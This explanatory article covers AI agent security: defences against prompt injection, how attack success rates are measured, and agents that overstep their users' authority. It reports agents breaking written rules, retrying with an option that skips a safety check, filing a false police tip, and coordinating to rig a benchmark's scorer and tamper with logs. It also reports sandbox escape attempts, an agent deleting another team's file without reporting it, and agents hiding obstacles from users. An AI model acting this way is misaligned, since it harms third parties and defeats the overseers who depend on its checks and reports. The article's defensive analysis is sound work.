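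Controls like this work best at protecting secrets. They don't stop an injected instruction to delete the mailbox, because deletion sends no private data anywhere, so the developer has to rely on the bin and the backups. Data can also leak through services that the agent has good reason to use. If an agent may upload files to a popular storage service, an attacker can open an account there and tell the agent to upload the files to a shared folder. The developer then has to check the account as well as the service, just as Anthropic's proxy for GitHub checks the branch.

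### How CaMeL keeps a stranger's text from choosing actions

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a design that assumes the model *will* believe the lie. It builds on Willison's idea of dividing the work between two language models, one that plans and another that handles untrusted text. Suppose a user asks it to find the total on the plumber's latest invoice and email that to the accountant. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, describes the parts of the original design. For this request they would work as follows:

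1. A planning model receives the user's request and none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: find the plumber's latest invoice, extract the total, look up the accountant in the contacts, send the total.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program and makes every tool call.
3. When a line needs someone to make sense of messy text, the interpreter passes the invoice to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as "£240".
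4. The interpreter keeps a record with each value of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the values and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may well follow it. But the plan already exists and that model can't add steps to it, so the worst it can do is return a false value.

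A false value can still be dangerous. If the user had asked to send the total to the address *on the invoice*, an attacker could change the address and receive the email without altering the plan. This is why CaMeL keeps the records in step 4. A policy might allow emails to an address from the user's contacts but block emails to an address that came from a message. It might also block sending a confidential file to anyone outside the file's list of readers.

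No policy would catch the error if an invoice caused the quarantined model to read £240 as £2,400, because the accountant is a permitted recipient and the plan called for a number. CaMeL can therefore control what an agent does with a stranger's text, but it cannot ensure that what the agent reports from it is true.

The design also struggles when the user can't say in advance what should happen. If someone asks an agent to do whatever their landlord's letter requires, the planning model can't plan the steps because they depend on what the letter says. In the 2025 paper that introduced CaMeL, Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

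Despite that drawback, CaMeL was much safer than the alternatives. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as eliminating nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it was substantially more secure in AgentDojo than spotlighting, limiting the tools available for each task, or "sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The same paper predicts that the drawback will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

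That may be right about benchmark tasks, which come with clear instructions. People's requests are often vaguer, and better planning can't supply information that is only in the landlord's letter. Someone also has to write policies for every tool, and strict policies will block some legitimate requests. CaMeL seems best suited to repeated jobs with serious consequences, such as paying invoices, where a company can write the rules once and use them thousands of times.

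### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer who can't rebuild an agent around an interpreter can still limit which abilities it has at once. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three: processing untrusted inputs, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises giving an agent at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

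Meta's invented examples each restrict a different property:

| Agent | What the developer restricts | How |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Actions and communication | The user confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources return |
| Web research assistant | Private data | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins |
| Internal coding agent | Untrusted inputs | A filter admits only material from approved authors |

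An email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading messages only from close friends, working without access to private data, or sending messages only to trusted recipients unless the user has checked the draft. The last is the natural choice for most people, since an assistant that ignores unknown senders would miss messages from new customers, and one without access to private data could not read the inbox.

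The rule's great advantage is that a developer can apply it before running any tests, because it doesn't depend on how often the model follows hidden instructions. But the restrictions have to work in practice. An assistant that reads only messages from close friends may still be exposed if a friend forwards a stranger's message or a criminal takes over the friend's account. Meta itself warns that users may confirm a warning without reading it, so when an assistant satisfies the rule by asking for approval, its safety depends on how carefully the user reads each request.

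An agent with only two of the properties can also do some harm. The research assistant might fill in a stranger's form with abuse or spam, even though it has no access to its user's private data. An assistant that can read mail but not send it might repeat an attacker's false claim as fact. Meta acknowledges that the rule is not meant to prevent spam or misinformation in an agent's answers.

David C recommends a related principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an agent reading a newsletter shouldn't be able to search the user's mailbox, because few people would let the newsletter's sender do that. This principle is stricter than Meta's rule, and harder to apply when an agent summarizes forty messages from forty senders, unless it reads each one separately.

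### What a 0.5% attack success rate means

Restrictions have drawbacks for users, so developers have good reason to measure how often attacks succeed. According to figures reported in June 2026, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. How much protection that gives a user depends on what the testers counted and how hard the attackers tried.

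In November 2025, Anthropic described a test of an earlier version of the product. An automated attacker tried and combined techniques known to work, adapting as it went, with 100 attempts in each test environment. About 1% of its attacks succeeded, which Anthropic called a "meaningful risk". In an August 2025 test of Anthropic's browser agent, quoted by Willison, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without protections, across 123 test cases. The unprotected rate was higher in 2026, at 31.5%, more likely because the attacks got better than because the models got worse.

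OpenAI's September figures show how much results depend on the test. OpenAI reported an average per attack on its internal tests. On an outside test by the security firm Gray Swan, it reported a *cumulative* rate, which counts a scenario as lost if any of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic's models have also undergone a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results for two of those models.

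| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal indirect attacks, average per attack | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks on OpenAI models, any success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Gray Swan's attacks on Anthropic models, after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |

Astra's failure rate was 18 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's on OpenAI's own test, but only about three times lower on Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's figures cover 15 attempts, which explains little of this difference. If the attempts were independent, the failure rates per attempt would be about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, still only a three- or fourfold improvement. A plausible reason for the difference is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red's attacks in the internal test. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks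 came from its own arenas earlier in 2026 and may have had less in common with the training. But they were also a fixed collection, so nobody had adapted them to Astra's weaknesses.

The last two rows allow a comparison between companies, with Opus 5 at 2.0% and Astra at 8.5%. Both results come from the same tester and the same number of attempts, so this is about the fairest comparison available, but it is still weak evidence because the companies may have used different selections of attacks, model settings and safeguards. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. Anthropic's September tests of Fable 5.1 included a classifier that can pass a suspicious request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they measured a whole product rather than one model.

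Earlier in 2026, even this much information was hard to find. VentureBeat compared three developers' publications and found that only one reported how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts, or gave results both with and without safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that such percentages describe attacks in a test, not the probability of a real breach. The two differ partly because most of the mail a person receives contains no attack.

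The figures also go out of date quickly. In September, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the outside benchmark. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warned that the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. By November, Fable 5.1 had a successor, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Users also can't assume that the best score in a model family applies to every model in it. By Cross's figure, 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Sol, about 14 times the rate for Astra.

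### When a perfect score meets a new attack

The Decoder also reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios when running in Anthropic's own software. An outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Code in auto mode across 72 scenarios, each run ten times.

On 26 August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a chain of attacks on the same model in the same mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the chain worked in three out of five runs, and that two versions of a variant worked in three and four out of five. Rehberger acknowledged that five runs are far too few to establish the success rate, but three successes in five would be almost impossible if the true rate were 0.5%.

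Both results can be correct, because the evaluation measured how the model handled 72 known scenarios, while Rehberger looked for one that nobody had included, as a real attacker would. *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses, just as developers have an interest in low attack success rates, but a successful attack is easier to check than a claim that none exists.

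### One hundred attempts

Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%.

By the same formula, an attacker with a 31.5% chance per attempt would have better than even odds of at least one success after two attempts. With the safeguards reducing that chance to 0.5%, it would take 139 attempts. This is a large improvement against someone who has to write every message by hand, but it helps much less against a program that can send a thousand.

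Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat cites a February 2026 system card in which attacks on a Claude model succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries and nearly 100% long before the 200th. Repetition added less than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt. Even with safeguards switched on, the success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

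Attempts also aren't independent if the attacker learns from each refusal, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed. The attacker can also practise on their own copy of the agent before sending anything. An attacker who uses only the attacks that work can succeed more often than a published average suggests, because the average includes the attacks that fail.

When an attacker sends the same email to many agents, the number of victims varies more if the agents tend to fail together. Suppose an email goes to 1,000 agents and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it. The expected number of victims is five, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, the number will almost always be between one and ten. But the agents may all run the same model. In the most extreme case, one email in 200 would fool every agent and the rest would fool none. The average would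 still be five victims per email, but the developer could go from a year without leaks to 1,000 at once. The restructuring email, which worked half the time, falls between these extremes.

### Whether anyone can solve it

According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C, writing for the NCSC that month, thought there was "a good chance" that nobody would ever properly mitigate it the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection. Willison quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote in August 2025 that "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

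Attack success rates have fallen a long way since then, and an optimist could say that the problem is close to solved when only one attack in 500 succeeds. OpenAI expects that an intelligent enough model will eventually resist social engineering better than a person does, although such a model may not always be affordable or practical. If so, demanding a complete solution would hold agents to a standard that no office meets, since staff also fall for convincing emails.

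The optimist and David C are mostly answering different questions. David C claims that nothing in a language model *guarantees* a separation between orders and other text, and better training doesn't refute that. The test results measure how often this lack of a guarantee leads to failure. A low enough rate would be enough if failures were only accidental, but attackers search for the rare failure and then repeat it.

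OpenAI replies that companies already employ people whom strangers can deceive. Because a company expects its customer service workers to sometimes hear false stories about missing refunds, it caps the refunds they can give and has other systems flag suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends building the controls that a human would face in the agent's position.

The comparison is a good guide to design, but it understates the danger in one respect. A trick that deceives one clerk may fail on the next, who has a different temperament and may have heard about the first attempt. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, and an attacker can practice on one copy for weeks without making it more likely to detect the attack. Limits that are adequate for a human clerk may therefore be too loose for an agent that answers ten thousand customers. A company might need to cap the total refunds its agents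 give in an hour as well as the size of each refund.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several universities, proposes that developers treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. It treats work on the model's own resistance as a complement. CaMeL shows that enforcing security in the surrounding system is possible for at least some tasks. David C also emphasizes safeguards that don't rely on a language model, and suggests judging a design by the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

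Some useful agents pass that test today. A stranger who took over an agent that compares train times in a signed-out browser could make it recommend the wrong train. One who took over the assistant in the permission table could mislead the user about a message, move mail to the bin and put false entries in the calendar, but could send something only if the user approved it. Many people would accept those risks for the time these agents save.

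David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. For example, a law firm might want an assistant that reads mail from anyone, opens confidential client files and answers without supervision. If 0.5% of attacks succeeded, the firm should not deploy it. It should probably not deploy it at 0.05% either, because opposing parties would have the motive and time to find an email that works.

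## Keeping an agent within what its user authorised

An agent could do things its user never authorised even if no stranger got an instruction into its mailbox. These actions have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Sometimes an agent misunderstands what the user has authorised. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a cluster of computers. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job might have belonged to someone else. If it had first shown the user the job's name, the user could have corrected any mistake.

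An overeager agent understands the request but takes initiative that the user would not approve. Anthropic says that when Claude could not upload a report to one of the company's internal drives, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The user needed a limit on where Claude could put the report. Asking them to confirm that it was the right report would not have helped, because Claude already had the right one.

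An agent may also recognise a restriction and break it anyway. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave models hacking exercises with written rules and did not prompt them to cheat. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions it treated as acceptable.

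An agent's action alone often doesn't show which of these causes was behind it. In another case from Anthropic's log, a safety check stopped an agent from deploying some software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. It may have mistaken the failure for a glitch, or it may have deliberately ignored the check. A developer who sees only the second command can't tell which, so the defences have to work for both.

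Clearer instructions solve part of the problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes how the security firm Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises with three versions of the instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest version, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and an instruction not to cheat increased cheating in four models. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. Much of the original cheating may have come from models that didn't treat a web search as off limits, which a sentence in the instructions can fix. To prevent the rest, a developer needs permissions or checks that the model can't override.

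### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of such behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

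Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. On 18 July the model wrote to the police, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

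Anthropic said that all the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world effects. That may be true of the false tip, which the police said was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

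The false tip doesn't fit neatly under misunderstanding, overeager help or disregard, because the model invented the task itself and submitting the form broke none of the listed rules. The list covered passwords, purchases and destruction, but not submitting false information. A longer list could cover this case but would still miss others. It is safer to let an agent read whatever its task needs and require permission for anything that reaches another person than to list what it may not do.

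### 1,200 agents and a message board

Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe incident OpenAI had seen. It happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours, they developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

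noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the number of messages at more than 70,000 and the number of agents in the attack at 700. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so a record that an agent can alter is poor evidence of what it did. The investigation was short, at six days on OpenAI's premises, but METR did it without payment.

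The agents overreached in pursuit of their assigned goal, which was to improve a score. The separate sandboxes and the other company's systems were obstacles to doing so. An ordinary agent can face a smaller version of this situation whenever a website refuses it access or a test fails.

The break-in was one of tens of thousands of cases under review, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, which Mills (2026) wrote for Axios in late September. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining cases in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Unnamed sources told Mills that models had escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites and tried to bypass monitors, both in internal tests and in the real world. Most of the cases had caused no known harm, and many of the attempts had failed.

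### What the test incidents mean for ordinary users

The total is alarming, but it is a poor measure of how often an agent misbehaves. Some of the tests deliberately provoke misbehaviour, and companies run hundreds of thousands of them or more. Mills notes that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one experiment where it couldn't solve the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. A million runs of a family's email assistant might produce far fewer, because most email tasks can be done without escaping a sandbox.

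The most dramatic incidents also happened under conditions that consumers don't meet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

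The false belief that everything was simulated only partly explains the break-ins. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm. Not every case depended on a configuration error, either. In UK AISI hacking tests, run with the safeguards off and internet access deliberately switched on, the same model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that these actions affected real people and organisations.

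The false tip is better evidence about everyday agents because the task involved no hacking, and the agent opened pages and filled in forms, as a consumer's browsing agent does. Some harm has also reached ordinary people directly. In one episode in Mills's report, OpenAI agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Those users could be affected even if they had never given an agent any permission.

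Developers can also take a long time to discover a break-in. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four break-ins. The fourth happened in January 2026 but was discovered only in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A household or small company has no such archive and nobody to search it, so it needs a warning at the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes this kind of warning for tests. When a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, a monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

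### How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks

Finding out whether one company's agents overstep more than another's requires testing several models on the same tasks, so incident reports can't provide this comparison. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, uses shared tasks. One of its tests gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios to measure reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without properly doing the job.

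Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams of programmers. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

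| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* ("OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than competitors", 2026).

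Each percentage is an average of the cheating rates in the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as Fable 5.2. A model that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario would get the same score. A developer could guard against the first model's cheating by keeping it away from one kind of task, but would have to watch the second model all the time.

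The percentages also don't mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on 62.8% of a user's errands. Gray Swan calls the tasks ordinary, but it presumably chose ones that offer an opportunity to cheat, and many errands don't. Some kinds of cheating also matter more to users than others, since many people have a shared folder but few have a scoring program for an agent to tamper with. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to stop developers training on them, so outsiders can't check how many resemble the case of the deleted file.

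Even with these reservations, the range from under 1% to over 60% is too wide for details of the test to explain, so a developer's choice of model matters. Knowing which company made a model doesn't help much with that choice, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If the same is true of these models, a high score may indicate a risk of misbehaviour beyond the tasks in the test.

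### Do people read approval prompts?

Requiring an agent to ask permission can stop it from overstepping, but only if the user reads the request. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't by itself prove fatigue, because if 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, a careful person would approve 99.9% of them. The important figure is how many dangerous commands people refuse.

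To measure how often people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

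Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the check had allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If the tester and the check could each have vetoed commands, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the check missed, less than half their usual rate, so those commands were probably hard for people to recognise too.

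Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Some of the drop may come from differences in which testers got that far, since a tester who clicks through everything reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than one who reads them all.

Parts of the design probably made people do worse than they would in their own work. A destructive command in someone else's test environment threatens nothing the tester owns, and a paid tester has a reason to finish quickly. The testers also had no plans of their own for the code, so they couldn't notice when a command conflicted with them. Other parts should have helped them. They knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were more blatant than much real overreach. The net effect is unclear, but it would have to be very large to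 explain the gap between 14% and 89%.

The experiment also leaves out false alarms, so a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for these sessions, but in an earlier test on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

Anthropic had a clear interest in the result because it sells a product that becomes more useful the less often it stops to ask. The company published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, next to a claim that business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more sets of code changes. The vendor recorded the testers' choices, which makes miscounting less likely, but Anthropic ran the comparison and decided what to compare. The result is good evidence that *typical* clicking gives weak protection, but it does not show that the check is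 better than a careful person who knows the project.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people choose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories for Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching to manual approval for work on live systems. If others do the same, manual sessions will include the riskiest work and so contain more serious accidents, however well people review them.

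### Why the same check missed 17% in March

In March 2026, Anthropic had published a higher miss rate for auto mode, 17%, against 11% in the August experiment. The way the check works helps explain the difference. A language model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve the action. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the same information again with longer reasoning.

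Anthropic tested both steps on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged later. The quick step alone missed 6.6% of them, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, or about one in twelve. Adding the second step cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That trade-off may be reasonable, since people who are interrupted every twelve actions are likely to switch the check off.

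The March actions were also harder to judge. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. In August, the dangerous command replaced an ordinary prompt partway through the session, so the user's earlier messages probably contained little that the check could mistake for consent.

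Anthropic had improved the check in the meantime. In a pilot with the AI safety company Apollo Research, the check's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The difference between the two published rates may be due to chance. The 17% rate is based on nine misses in only 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, which includes August's 11%.

Neither rate is a reliable guide to the check's accuracy on vague requests. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the check might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. An independent test on ambiguous requests later found far more misses. People often give vague instructions, especially outside programming, so developers should test a check on requests worded as their own users would word them.

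### One thousand dangerous commands

The published rates are easier to compare as numbers of commands. Suppose that agents attempt 1,000 dangerous ones:

| Who decides | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, whole experiment | 136 | 864 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 50 | about 950 |
| Automatic check, August commands | 890 | 110 |
| Check and tester, each with a veto | 896 | 104 |
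| Automatic check, March actions | 830 | 170 |

The check lets through about an eighth as many as the testers did on the same commands. The March row covers a different, harder kind of action, and nobody has measured how typical users would do on such actions.

Letting 110 through is much better than letting 864 through, but it would still be disastrous if each one could wipe a company's only database. The check therefore can't replace the narrow permissions and separate backups that would have protected PocketOS. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

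If one action in 10,000 were dangerous (an illustrative figure), those 1,000 commands would come with about 10 million harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the check would also wrongly block 40,000 of the harmless commands, or about 45 for every dangerous one it stopped. By comparison, asking users to approve every action would mean about 10 million prompts. The false alarms would be intolerable if each one ended the task, but in auto mode the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. The check hands over to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

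### Asking less often, and about the right things

The automatic check often got questions of consent wrong, and users know better than any software what they meant. But the testers missed one bad command among many good ones, and software can screen for these without the fatigue that affects people. This suggests leaving routine commands to an automatic check and saving the user's attention for decisions about intent.

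A plan is a good place to ask for the user's attention, because Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual requests. Many of those rejections must be about taste or method rather than danger, but they show that people read plans. Approval should cover only what is in the plan. If the plan was to archive old messages and the agent then tries to delete them, the harness should stop it and ask the user.

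During the work, an agent should ask for approval only before actions that are irreversible or visible to other people. Some of Anthropic's customers have arrived at this rule on their own. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, and an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who reads Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Customer stories on a company's website are weak evidence that its product works well, but these exceptions are more believable because they count against the sales pitch. They also match the delegation regret of the students whose email went out before they had seen it. Under this rule, the agent in Philadelphia would have had to ask before sending its tip.

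Developers shouldn't expect users to make this division themselves. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students did 16 tasks in a system for managing posts and user accounts. Some had to work by hand, some had an assistant available, and the rest were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Those with an assistant did not systematically avoid using it for riskier operations such as deletion. About half of the variation in how much they used it came from differences between people. The students had little to lose because the posts and accounts weren't their own, but a default that protects only users who ask for it would have left many of them unprotected. Developers should set a cautious default for each kind of action and let users adjust it.

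When a prompt does appear, it should show the exact effect of the action. These invented prompts are based on the cases above and on another from Anthropic's log:

| Vague prompt | Prompt that shows the effect |
|---|---|
| Allow the agent to clean up branches? | Permanently delete 14 branches from the shared repository, nine of them created by other people? |
| Allow the agent to submit this form? | Send the text below to the police as a tip about a homicide? |
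| Allow the agent to set up billing access? | Give the agent full control of the company's cloud account? You asked for read-only access to billing. |

The harness should write this text from the action itself, not from the model's description of it. If the model chose an action because it misunderstood the task, the same misunderstanding will make its description wrong. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automatic check because they could be persuasive, and they could sway a tired person just as easily.

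Users also need to be able to set limits for a particular task, such as "use only this folder", "contact nobody" or "publish nothing". The harness must enforce those limits, because Kouremetis's results show that a written prohibition does not prevent all overreach. In auto mode, for example, the check is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to send them must run the command personally or leave auto mode.

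Permissions should also expire when the task ends, because permanent ones tend to grow wider than people realise. In June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers this practically the same as allowing any command. Many of those users probably only wanted to stop one repeated permission prompt. A button labelled "allow this script until the task ends" would have done that without granting such broad access.

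An agent that respects its limits will sometimes be unable to finish, and the user needs to know when that happens. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on failures to disclose such obstacles, which OpenAI calls blocker deception. At the launch in November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, and that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. An agent that exceeds its limits may also conceal things from the user. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases with elements of both overreach and concealment, and in five of them the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents in that collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring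 could have caught every case.

A developer can have the harness compare the agent's final report with a log that the agent can't edit, and add any change that the report leaves out. If the developer's own tests give credit only for finished tasks, an agent that stops at a login page scores worse than one that finds a way around it. The tests should also give credit for an accurate report of failure, such as "I couldn't open the third invoice because the site requires a login, so this total covers only two."

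## Letting an agent spend money, and who pays when it errs

Developers can cap in advance how much money an agent can lose, and someone can repay the user if the agent wastes money. Spending caps are now fairly well developed, but there is much less agreement about who should repay the user.

### One pair of boots, from instruction to settlement

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy black waterproof walking boots, size 9, for under $150. The agent searches several shops and adds a pair to its basket, and the shop returns a total that includes delivery. Once the user or the agent approves the total, the agent submits a payment credential. The shop's payment processor sends the charge through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which accepts or refuses it. If the bank accepts, the shop ships the boots. Settlement, the transfer of money between the banks, usually follows within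 days.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, requires the user to approve each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The user first reviews the items, the total and the card. The card network supplies a payment token, a substitute card number, so neither the shop nor the agent receives the real one (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa*, 2026).

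A purchase can go wrong in several places, and each needs a different control:

| What goes wrong | Example | Control | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|---|
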